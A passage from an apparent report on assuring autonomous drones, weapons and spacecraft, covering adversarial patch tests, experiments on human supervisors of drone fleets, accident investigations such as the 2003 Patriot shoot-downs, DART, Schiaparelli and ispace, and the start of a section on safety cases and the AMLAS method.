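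The tests took place indoors, with wall-mounted cameras supplying the position, and covered only attacks that overload the computer. As in the HACMS helicopter trial, the result also holds only if the attacker cannot break out of the compartment.

### How long a passed test stays valid

Passing an attack test means that a particular group of people, with the time, access and skill they had, failed to defeat one version of a system. The result may be different if any of these change. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a patch detector that worked well on the dataset used to train it. On sharper images from other datasets, one measure of its accuracy fell by 50 percent and a stricter one by 80 percent.

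Defences can also rank differently in physical tests than in digital ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests of printed patches in 540 photographs, taken at various distances, angles and light levels. One defence that had done well in digital tests fell behind many others because it mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture.

Enemies change their methods faster than militaries change their purchasing rules. Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its radio link in Ukraine in 2022. CSIS reports that the company then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a replacement.

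Computer security tests may now become outdated even faster. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built. Although a simulated network differs from a flight computer, a system that has withstood only human attackers may need testing again with models like these.

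An approval based on an attack test should record who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they had and which version they tested. It should also have an expiry date. Approval of a drone's recogniser in Ukraine might last a few weeks, but it should end sooner if the enemy captures a working drone, because the next attackers can practise on it.

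## Experiments on people who supervise autonomous systems

Many approvals, including some under MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09, rely on a person to watch the machine and stop it if it goes wrong. Researchers have tested supervisors in simulators, in field exercises and on the space station. The results depend mostly on how often and how quickly the machine needs help.

### Watching for something rare

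In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 25 percent in the second. Supervising a reliable machine is a similar job, since almost nothing happens for hours.

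Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six certified pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. Each pilot supervised a simulated fleet around Dallas for two one-hour sessions, with about 30 drones in the air in the first and about 76 in the second. The drones made their deliveries by themselves, and the pilot's main control was the ability to pause the whole fleet. Near the end of each session, a weather notice changed to conditions in which the pilot should have paused it. In the first session, four of the six had not acted two minutes later, judging by their answers to the researchers' questions, and three still had not after more than five.

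The researchers rated the pilots' awareness as good to very good because the pilots answered about 93 percent of the questions in the first session correctly. But seven of the eight wrong answers were about the weather change, the only event that called for stopping the fleet. The pilots did better in the second session, which had more than twice as many drones, probably because they had learned to expect the weather notice.

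### How many machines one person can watch

The Wing pilots' workload was not significantly higher with 76 drones than with 30. It mostly stayed in the normal range, although the researchers' computer model had predicted overload in both sessions. The researchers conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that pilots perform worse with more aircraft. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six pilots whose drones rarely needed their intervention.

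Other experiments found limits at much smaller numbers. In *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance*, 16 operators searched an area with two to four air and ground vehicles. They searched more slowly and had a higher workload when they had more vehicles. In an older simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight and performed worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. They kept track of 5 to 10 drones, but with up to 15 they began to wait for alerts and react to them.

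These numbers differ partly because the machines needed different amounts of attention. Suppose a drone flies alone for nine minutes and then needs its operator for one. One person could keep ten such drones going if no two needed help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the calculation because drones can need help at the same time. If three do, the last one waits two minutes, and it may not be able to fly safely for that long. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used earlier experiments to build a model in which each extra vehicle adds less to what the operator achieves, until further vehicles reduce it.

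The largest field test took place at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one commander in a virtual-reality headset directing up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles. The commander assigned tasks to groups, and the software chose and steered the individual robots. Sensors recorded the commander's heartbeat, breathing and voice, and a program used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Of its 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent showed overload, equivalent to about half an hour out of 17 hours. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams says that overload was frequent but lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

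The team answers the question in its paper's title with "Yes!", but only two people served as commander, and both had helped build the system. They also had a reliable communications link, which an enemy would try to disrupt.

A low average workload also matters less than the workload when something goes wrong. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots while sensors measured their heart rate and sweating. Both rose when a plan failed and the operator had to find another, and stayed fairly steady otherwise. A supervisor who copes easily for most of a shift may therefore have little spare capacity when a plan fails.

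Sudden increases in the number of drones can also cause errors. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers short clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones changed by two or four between clips, but fell when the number rose by eight or more. Operators face this kind of increase when they take over a colleague's drones mid-mission.

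### Trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Horowitz is the former official who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's weapons directive.)

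Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Some background in AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, though the differences are modest.

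Changing an answer is also a rough measure of bias, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In five practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

A follow-up experiment gave some reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could stand in for the military in their study. They had reasoned that junior personnel would do this job and that nothing suggested they would do it differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. The cadets also had much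 higher practice scores (77 percent correct, compared with 52 percent). The difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so military training may have helped. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people started using chatbots in between, which could also explain the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, so there was nothing to change. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, which is nearly every easier round in which the AI advised them.

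Cadets are closer to soldiers than the general public is, but a 12-minute survey involves no fatigue, danger or commander demanding an answer. The survey tested whether people follow bad advice, but could not test whether they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is a serious risk for anyone supervising an armed drone. Trained crews can also misjudge their systems' output in combat. Patriot crews trusted wrong classifications in 2003. The USS Vincennes's system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

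### Supervising across a delay

Space agencies have studied how delays in communication with the ground affect crews. Kintz and colleagues (2016) had three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 people on the ground carry out tasks with and without an added delay of 50 seconds each way. After each task, they rated their mood, their performance and the quality of communication. With the delay, communication and the crew's well-being were worse and frustration was higher. In interviews, the astronauts said they had the most trouble with tasks that needed a lot of discussion with the ground.

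NASA tested longer communication delays in 2012 in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat in Houston. Crews and flight controllers worked through routine jobs, equipment failures and medical emergencies with delays of up to five minutes each way. Their workload generally rose with the delay. When NASA gave them text messaging, clearer procedures and better warning displays, the crew's workload no longer rose as the delay increased from 50 seconds to five minutes.

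The crews coped largely by making more decisions themselves, which is possible only with a crew on board. These experiments also relied mainly on people's own ratings. They provide little evidence about whether a controller on Earth could catch a mistake by software on an uncrewed craft.

### When the right to intervene is empty

To stop a mistake, a supervisor must detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, which the machine must then carry out. Together, these steps must take less time than the mistake takes to cause harm.

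Suppose an attack drone flying at 25 metres a second locks on to the wrong vehicle from 500 metres away. It will hit in 20 seconds. If its operator is supervising ten drones and looks at each camera picture in turn for, say, two seconds, it will take about 10 seconds on average to get back to that drone.

| Step | Watching one drone | Watching ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 s | 14 s |
| Understand | 4 s | 4 s |
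| Decide | 3 s | 3 s |
| Transmit | 1 s | 1 s |
| Act (the drone turns away) | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 15 s | 25 s |

An operator watching one drone can stop an attack with 5 seconds to spare. An operator watching ten has the same formal authority but will succeed only about a quarter of the time, by happening to look at the right picture soon enough. Neither operator can stop an attack if an enemy jams the link.

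Average takeover times can also mislead, because some people take much longer than others. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people in a driving simulator took back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. Someone who has not been steering must first work out what the vehicle is doing and why. This was much easier for the safety pilots on the X-62A, because they sat in the aircraft and watched a single agent.

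If twenty drones made the same mistake at once, an operator who needed 15 seconds to stop each one would take five minutes to stop them all one after another. A single command that stops every drone, like the Wing pilots' pause button, would avoid this delay.

### Attempts at repair

Commanders can make some decisions in advance by limiting where a machine may go and what it may do. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. In those trials, the aircraft had to rely on instructions the commander had already given them. Deciding in advance removes the need for a fast response, but the commander has to foresee what the aircraft will encounter.

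Designers can also build in decision points, such as a final confirmation before an attack, where the machine waits for a person. A slow operator then causes a missed attack instead of a wrong one, but an operator with automation bias may confirm too readily.

Better controls can reduce the attention each machine needs. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people tried to herd 25 simulated robots into a pen. They got about 10 in by direct remote control, and about 20 when they steered the group through a helper robot, as a shepherd uses a dog. The experiment did not test whether they would notice a faulty robot. The display matters too. An early version of the FleetScape display zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected and followed it. This made taking over faster, but pilots complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so Xu and colleagues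 made the view move more gently.

Telling people how far to trust a system may help if they know what to do with the information. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. However, the advice was equally likely to be right under either label, so the experiment doesn't show that the label improved the cadets' decisions. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, point out that advice is of no benefit if the operator can't understand it in time. Operators who repeatedly get such advice may ignore the system altogether or start to obey it without understanding.

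### How much credit a supervisor should get

One response to these results is to design supervision better, and much could be improved. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects on assuring autonomous systems. Only one, on ambulance calls, had used a method for understanding the wider work system, which includes the staff, their tasks and their organisation. Louder alerts, fewer machines per person or a better stop command could plausibly make many of the failures described above less common.

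A stricter response is to give no credit in the safety argument for a supervisor who can't act in time. This is right for a drone whose link is jammed or a lander near Mars, however good the display is. It also guards against developers adding a nominal supervisor just to get a milder rating for the software.

The two responses are compatible, because designers can improve supervision while safety engineers count only the benefit that tests have shown. Even a good supervisor may reduce risk less than people assume. If an operator notices nine in ten wrong targets and can stop eight in ten of those attacks in time, 28 percent of attacks on wrong targets still go ahead. The operator has cut the risk by a factor of less than four, while a backup that fails once in 1,000 times would cut it by a factor of 1,000.

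To show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors stop at least nine in ten dangerous errors, testers need only 29 successes in a row, using the crews, equipment and number of machines that the approval assumes. They would have to hide the errors among hours of normal operation, because supervisors who know an error is coming will do better than they would on an ordinary shift.

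## Operating records and accident investigations

Once a system is in service, its owners can measure how often it works and study its failures. One of the best public records is from NASA's Perseverance rover, which has to navigate between rocks by itself because its images take minutes to reach a driver on Earth.

The Perseverance rover reached marathon distance, 42.195 kilometres, on 14 June 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). It took five years and four months to do so, less than half the time the Opportunity rover needed. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance had steered itself for about 90 percent of its travels by its 1,312th Martian day. The figure for the Curiosity rover was about 6 percent.

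Engineers still plan the Perseverance rover's activities each day and mark zones that it must stay inside or avoid, as GPS Daily's *Perseverance rover cleared for long distance Mars exploration* explains. Within those limits, the navigation software examines the ground up to 15 metres ahead, works out where each wheel would go and chooses a path.

The rover is also very slow. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover Driving Record* reports that its longest drive in a single day, at the time, was 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes. At that average speed of 2.6 centimetres a second, the rover needed nearly ten minutes to cover the 15 metres it could examine. An attack drone flying at 25 metres a second covers that distance in 0.6 seconds. The rover can also stop whenever its software finds no safe path and wait for someone on Earth to look at the pictures.

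### How far a good record stretches

If Perseverance drove nine-tenths of its marathon distance by itself, it covered about 38 kilometres without an accident that ended the mission. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a claim of fewer than one such accident per 13 kilometres, approximately, at 95 percent confidence. Few people would risk a rover on that figure alone. Engineers have more confidence in Perseverance because they know why it is safe: it moves slowly, stays within its zones and can stop.

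A total distance also gives easy and difficult ground equal weight. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had survived 71 flights on Mars by January 2024. It navigated by following features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. On its 72nd flight it came down over smooth sand ripples with few features to follow, and the hard landing broke its rotor blades. NASA's investigators concluded that the lack of features had probably caused navigation errors. Most of the earlier flights had crossed rockier ground, so they were poor evidence of how the helicopter would perform over smooth sand.

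An operating record does not automatically apply to new software either. In December 2025 Perseverance made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that a generative AI model had planned. The rover had already driven itself for tens of kilometres, but its engineers still ran the commands through a virtual replica first and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. This was sensible because the rover's earlier record came from software that avoids nearby rocks and was not evidence about a model that plans a whole route.

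Weapons have almost no public operating record. Armies release footage of hits and their enemies release footage of wreckage, but neither side usually says how many weapons were launched. The success rates from Ukraine are estimates, and nobody has published a count of wrong targets to compare with the number of attacks. The Patriot air defence system in Iraq in 2003 is a rare exception.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

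American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk on 2 April when the software classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

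The British inquiry into the Tornado found several linked problems. The software's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply and had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters. They had about a minute to decide, and fired to protect themselves. The Register (2004) reports that the British defence minister also blamed inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology.

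The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. It found that the military's system for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already exposed this weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it.

The crews' procedures were also suited to attacks by many missiles at once, when automatic operation makes sense. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. But in 30 days, the batteries encountered only nine ballistic missiles, along with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A classifier that wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of those flights would have produced about four false targets, nearly half the number of real ones.

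Patriot did very well against missiles. Its batteries engaged all nine, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Patriot also killed three allied airmen that month, but an evaluation that looked only at interceptions would still have given it an almost perfect score.

The same two mistakes also give very different error rates, depending on the denominator:

| Compared with | Error rate |
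|---|---|
| Friendly flights | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Occasions when a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft, which the board put in the millions | Probably less than 1 in a million |
| Targets the board's summary describes Patriots firing at | 2 in 11 |

A manufacturer could truthfully quote the middle figure, but a pilot would care more about the first, and a battery commander about to fire would want to know the last. The board, whose full report is classified, recommended more operator control, better communications and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

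### A spacecraft that could not be called back

On 15 April 2005 NASA launched DART, a spacecraft designed to approach a small satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It could not receive commands, which its designers considered appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes how controllers watched it waste fuel for hours but could not intervene. DART hit the satellite about 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission.

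The trouble began in the navigation software, which estimated DART's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements:

1. The estimated and measured positions drifted so far apart that the software discarded its estimates and started again from the satellite navigation receiver's measurements.
2. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, which adds up to more than 100 metres in three minutes if nothing corrects it.
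3. A setting called the gain gave too little weight to new measurements, so the software could not correct the error.
4. About three minutes later, the gap was again too large, and the software started over.

The thrusters kept firing to correct errors that existed only in the software. DART was also supposed to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the satellite, and then start using a sensor that could measure the remaining distance. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept supplying the satellite's direction but not its distance, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite without being able to measure how far away it was.

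DART's collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of collision, the software calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that DART was moving away from it at 0.3 metres a second, when DART was actually moving forwards at 1.5 metres a second. Both spacecraft survived, and the satellite soon worked normally again.

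Simulations before launch had missed all this because they assumed that the receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the software used the speed measurement. The requirements allowed an error of up to 2 metres a second, but even an error of less than a third of that was too large for the software to handle. Close to launch, engineers had also corrected a units error in a simulation model. They then lowered the gain and skipped the proper tests of the new setting to keep the launch date. The investigators later showed that the original gain would have stopped the cycle.

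The team had analysed what would happen if navigation equipment stopped working, but not if it kept working with small errors. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft have a collision-avoidance sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. A runtime monitor also needs to be independent of the main sensors.

### A Mars lander below the ground

Europe's Schiaparelli lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016 to test equipment for a later mission. It opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound and began to swing. It briefly turned faster than its motion sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a "saturation" flag.

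While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. According to ESA's early findings, the flag stayed set for about a second. By then, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was off by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

The error did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. When the lander hangs straight down, the cosine is 1 and the altitude equals the distance. At a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so the software converts a correct radar distance of 4,000 metres to an altitude of nearly 3,900 metres below the ground.

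The software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. Its designers had assumed that the radar would be wrong in any disagreement, but also that the lander could not land without it. After five seconds, the software therefore used the radar anyway and combined its readings with the wrong orientation. This gave a negative altitude, which met the conditions for releasing the parachute and for shutting off the thrusters three seconds after they started. Schiaparelli was still 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for about 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

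The inquiry found that the software had performed as expected, according to its public summary, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017). Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured its duration when the project accepted the sensor or tested saturation afterwards. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the same calculation would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees.

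The project had relied on large numbers of random simulations, as NASA also does. But the simulated parachute did not pulse at supersonic speed as a real one does, and running more simulations could not correct that omission. Even so, one simulation before the flight had shown the lander turning at more than 150 degrees a second, and nobody had investigated a slightly worse case. When NASA ran its own more detailed model after the crash, the sensor saturated in many of the runs. The project had cancelled a planned drop test, but the test would not have helped because it would have taken place below the speed of sound.

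Any service record can hide faults. According to Tolker-Nielsen, if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed, and nobody would have found the other faults. Engineers would then have counted the landing as evidence for a parachute model that was badly wrong.

### A correct reading rejected over the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface when it slowed to less than 1 metre a second, upright, and appeared ready to touch down. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground, and it ran out of fuel first. It then fell, which from that height takes about 80 seconds and ends at more than 120 metres a second.

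The lander calculated its altitude from its own motion and checked the result with a laser rangefinder. The two agreed during the first part of the descent, ispace executives said in a briefing covered by SpaceNews. Then the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and the rangefinder correctly reported a sudden increase in altitude. The software was designed to reject readings far from its own estimate in case the rangefinder broke, so it ignored the rangefinder from then on.

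ispace (2023) partly blamed a decision to change the landing site after the design review of February 2021. The company had run many simulated landings, but these did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. ispace wrote that the software "did not perform as expected", which is true of what its designers wanted. But the filter did what they had designed it to do, which was to reject a reading that differed too much from the estimate.

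In June 2025 ispace lost its second lander. This time the company traced the problem to the rangefinder, which produced valid readings too late for the lander to brake. The two crashes show why it is difficult to choose a filter for sensor readings. A filter loose enough to accept readings showing a 3-kilometre cliff will also accept some faulty ones, but a stricter filter can reject the only correct information on board.

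On Schiaparelli, DART and the first ispace lander, sensor readings conflicted with the software's own estimates. DART's speed reading was wrong, whereas ispace's rangefinder and Schiaparelli's radar were right. A fixed rule to always trust the sensor, or always trust the estimate, would therefore have failed in at least one case. A third, independent measurement would have been more useful than such a rule.

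### Accidents in 2025 and 2026

On 23 June 2025 a US Navy drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and threw the captain of the support boat into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* attributes the acceleration to a command sent by mistake. In July, at another test off California, one of the Navy's drone boats stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat rammed it and rode over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme.

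No official investigation of either accident is public, so both accidents are much weaker evidence than the space accidents. The video shows that the second boat hit a stationary boat in daylight, but not whether the sensors missed the stalled boat, the software detected it and chose a bad path, or nobody had switched collision avoidance on. Each explanation would need a different repair. The two boats came from different makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, so part of the problem may lie in how the Navy ran them together.

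On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's two prototype uncrewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a review by the Air Force and the manufacturer found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both figures because they affect how sharply the aircraft responds to its controls.

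Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that this autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot" that decides on manoeuvres. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) adds that the autopilot was newly designed for this aircraft. Developers tend to concentrate on the unfamiliar AI, but an aircraft also depends on software that does ordinary arithmetic.

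On 21 May General Atomics announced that flights had resumed after a software update. The Air Force cited the crash as support for its policy of taking risks in testing rather than in operations. That policy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over empty desert. But neither the Air Force nor General Atomics has publicly explained how the error got through the ground tests, which other developers most need to know.

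### What the accidents have in common

| Accident | Equipment fault | Role of the software | Missing from earlier tests or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Transponder, probably | Broad rules matched a friendly jet | Threats specific to Iraq, and how to recognise false alarms |
| DART, 2005 | Speed reading slightly wrong, but within the allowed error | Could not handle errors that its requirements allowed | The wrong speed reading and the late change of gain |
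| Schiaparelli, 2016 | None | Did what its designers had specified | A saturated sensor and a realistic supersonic parachute |
| ispace, 2023 | None | Filter worked as designed | The terrain on the new route |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | None reported | Calculated weight and balance wrongly | Not public |

None of these five accidents came from random equipment failure alone, though a failed transponder probably contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The second ispace landing was closer to a simple equipment fault. In three of the five, the software worked as designed. At least four involved conditions that tests or training had left out. The Remote Agent's deadlock and Starship's delayed break-up also involved untested assumptions.

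Duplicate hardware would therefore have prevented few of these accidents. A second identical motion sensor on Schiaparelli would have saturated at the same moment, and a second computer running ispace's filter would have rejected the same correct reading. Higher code coverage would not have helped either mission, because the faulty instructions ran exactly as written. Asking what the software does when a sensor reaches its limit, or when the ground suddenly drops by 3 kilometres, might have helped.

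No official finding blames a learned component for any of these accidents. This is weak evidence in favour of learned components, because the older systems contained none and few later systems have used one to control anything dangerous. There is more reason to expect that learned components will also fail in conditions their developers did not account for. Those failures will be harder to investigate because, unlike the Schiaparelli inquiry, investigators will not be able to trace the error to a particular instruction.

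### Where investigations fall short

Investigators start from a crash, so they cannot establish how often crashes happen. They also rarely study missions that succeeded by luck. If five landers had the same fault and only one crashed, the inquiry would describe the fault well but would not show that the other four had it too.

Some accidents leave investigators with few records. The Schiaparelli Mars lander transmitted 8 kilobits of data a second during its descent and stored other data to send after landing, but the stored data were lost in the crash. A one-way attack drone destroys its onboard records even when it works properly. If jamming has also cut its data link, investigators may never learn why it selected the vehicle it hit.

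Identifying the underlying causes of an accident is partly a matter of judgment. DART's investigators blamed the type of contract, under which NASA left most design decisions to the supplier. NASA headquarters had the same facts but disagreed, replying that such contracts are fine if independent engineers review the concept and managers are strict. Companies that investigate their own accidents, as ispace did, also have a commercial interest in finding a cause they can fix before the next launch.

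Secrecy also limits the public record of accidents. NASA never released the full DART report because it contained export-controlled information, although the report was unclassified. The public report on Schiaparelli is likewise a shortened version. Secrecy may also have contributed to the DART accident itself, since the investigators found that worries about export rules had limited technical discussion with a foreign supplier.

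### Pooling the near misses

A shared incident database could make up for some of this, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a repository for this purpose. Suppose five operators use the same model of rangefinder, and each sees it fail briefly once in 200 flights. Each operator might dismiss its one case as a fluke. But if the pooled records show that all five failures happened over wet sand with the sun low, engineers know to test the rangefinder in those conditions.

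Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and others in US civil aviation. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to come forward. A military version would need similar protection for people who report, and restricted access to keep the reports from the enemy.

The database would also need the number of flights or attacks, the software version, and whether the link was working. Without the number of flights, the operator that reported its accidents most fully would look the most dangerous. The public AI Incident Database, for example, lists both Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, but the entries rest on press coverage such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), which can't be used to calculate a rate.

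Collecting lessons is also easier than getting people to use them. NASA's investigators found that DART's team could have avoided many of its mistakes by properly applying lessons recorded by earlier NASA projects. Exercises had also revealed the Patriot crews' identification problem.

A lesson can mislead people who apply it too literally. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended that landers check for impossible altitudes, including sudden changes of several kilometres, which would have caught Schiaparelli's error. But ispace's lander had a similar check, which rejected the correct reading at the crater rim. A useful database entry would therefore include the terrain, the sensors and what the software did after it found the disagreement, so that the next designer can judge whether the same remedy would suit their system.

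## Safety cases: combining the evidence into an approval decision

An official deciding whether to approve an autonomous system may receive proofs, test statistics, trial reports and accident records, each of which provides different information. A safety case combines them into one argument. Defence Standard 00-056 already requires British suppliers to provide one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls this kind of argument "the most suitable method" for increasingly autonomous systems, but notes that EASA's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention it.

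### Building a small safety case

A safety case starts from a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "this satellite will not damage the one it docks with". It then gives evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. It also states the context, which is the conditions in which the claim holds, and the assumptions, which are relied on without proof. Engineers often draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each kind of part, so that a reviewer can pick out any one and check what supports it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the system counts as unsafe until the argument convinces the reviewer otherwise.

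Suppose a small servicing satellite has to dock with another satellite while out of contact with the ground. A neural network steers it using camera images, and a laser rangefinder measures the distance. A simple monitor can override the network and brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. The docking port can withstand contact at up to 0.05 metres per second.

The top claim is that the satellite will either dock within that speed or back away, without help from the ground. The context is that the target has no crew, holds steady and has working docking equipment, and that the Sun is not shining into the camera. Three sub-claims support the top claim:

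| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite knows its distance from the target to within 0.1 metres | Thousands of laser readings of a mock-up | The real target reflects light like the mock-up |
| The monitor keeps the contact speed within the limit, whatever the network commands | A proof of the braking rule, and hardware tests with stuck valves | The distance is right to within 0.1 metres, and the thrusters deliver full braking |
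| If conditions leave the approved range, the satellite notices and retreats to a place where it can wait | Simulated faults, and a calculation that the waiting orbit is stable | The change shows up in some onboard measurement |

The distance measurement is the weakest part of the safety case. When the rangefinder reads 5 metres, the braking rule allows a speed of about 0.32 metres a second. If the true distance is 3 metres, the satellite will hit the target at about 0.2 metres a second, four times the limit, even if it brakes at once. The proof depends on a laboratory test of how light bounces off a mock-up, although it looks like the strongest evidence in the table.

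Real plans are structured similarly. *Safe AI* (2022) outlines a safety case for a spacecraft landing on an asteroid, with conventional verification for the planning software, separate evidence for the neural networks that interpret sensor data, and runtime monitors for the central safety properties. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an autonomous underwater vehicle's safety case, which includes a formal proof about the vehicle's safety controller.

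### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published the most detailed methods for writing such arguments. One of them, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers only the learned component and divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. A York team and the Scottish company Craft Prospect applied AMLAS to a neural network designed to spot wildfires from small satellites and send an alert to the ground. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as the first fully developed safety case for a learned component.

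| AMLAS stage | What the developers must show | The wildfire satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component | Locate fires within 200 metres, find 95 percent of them, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month |
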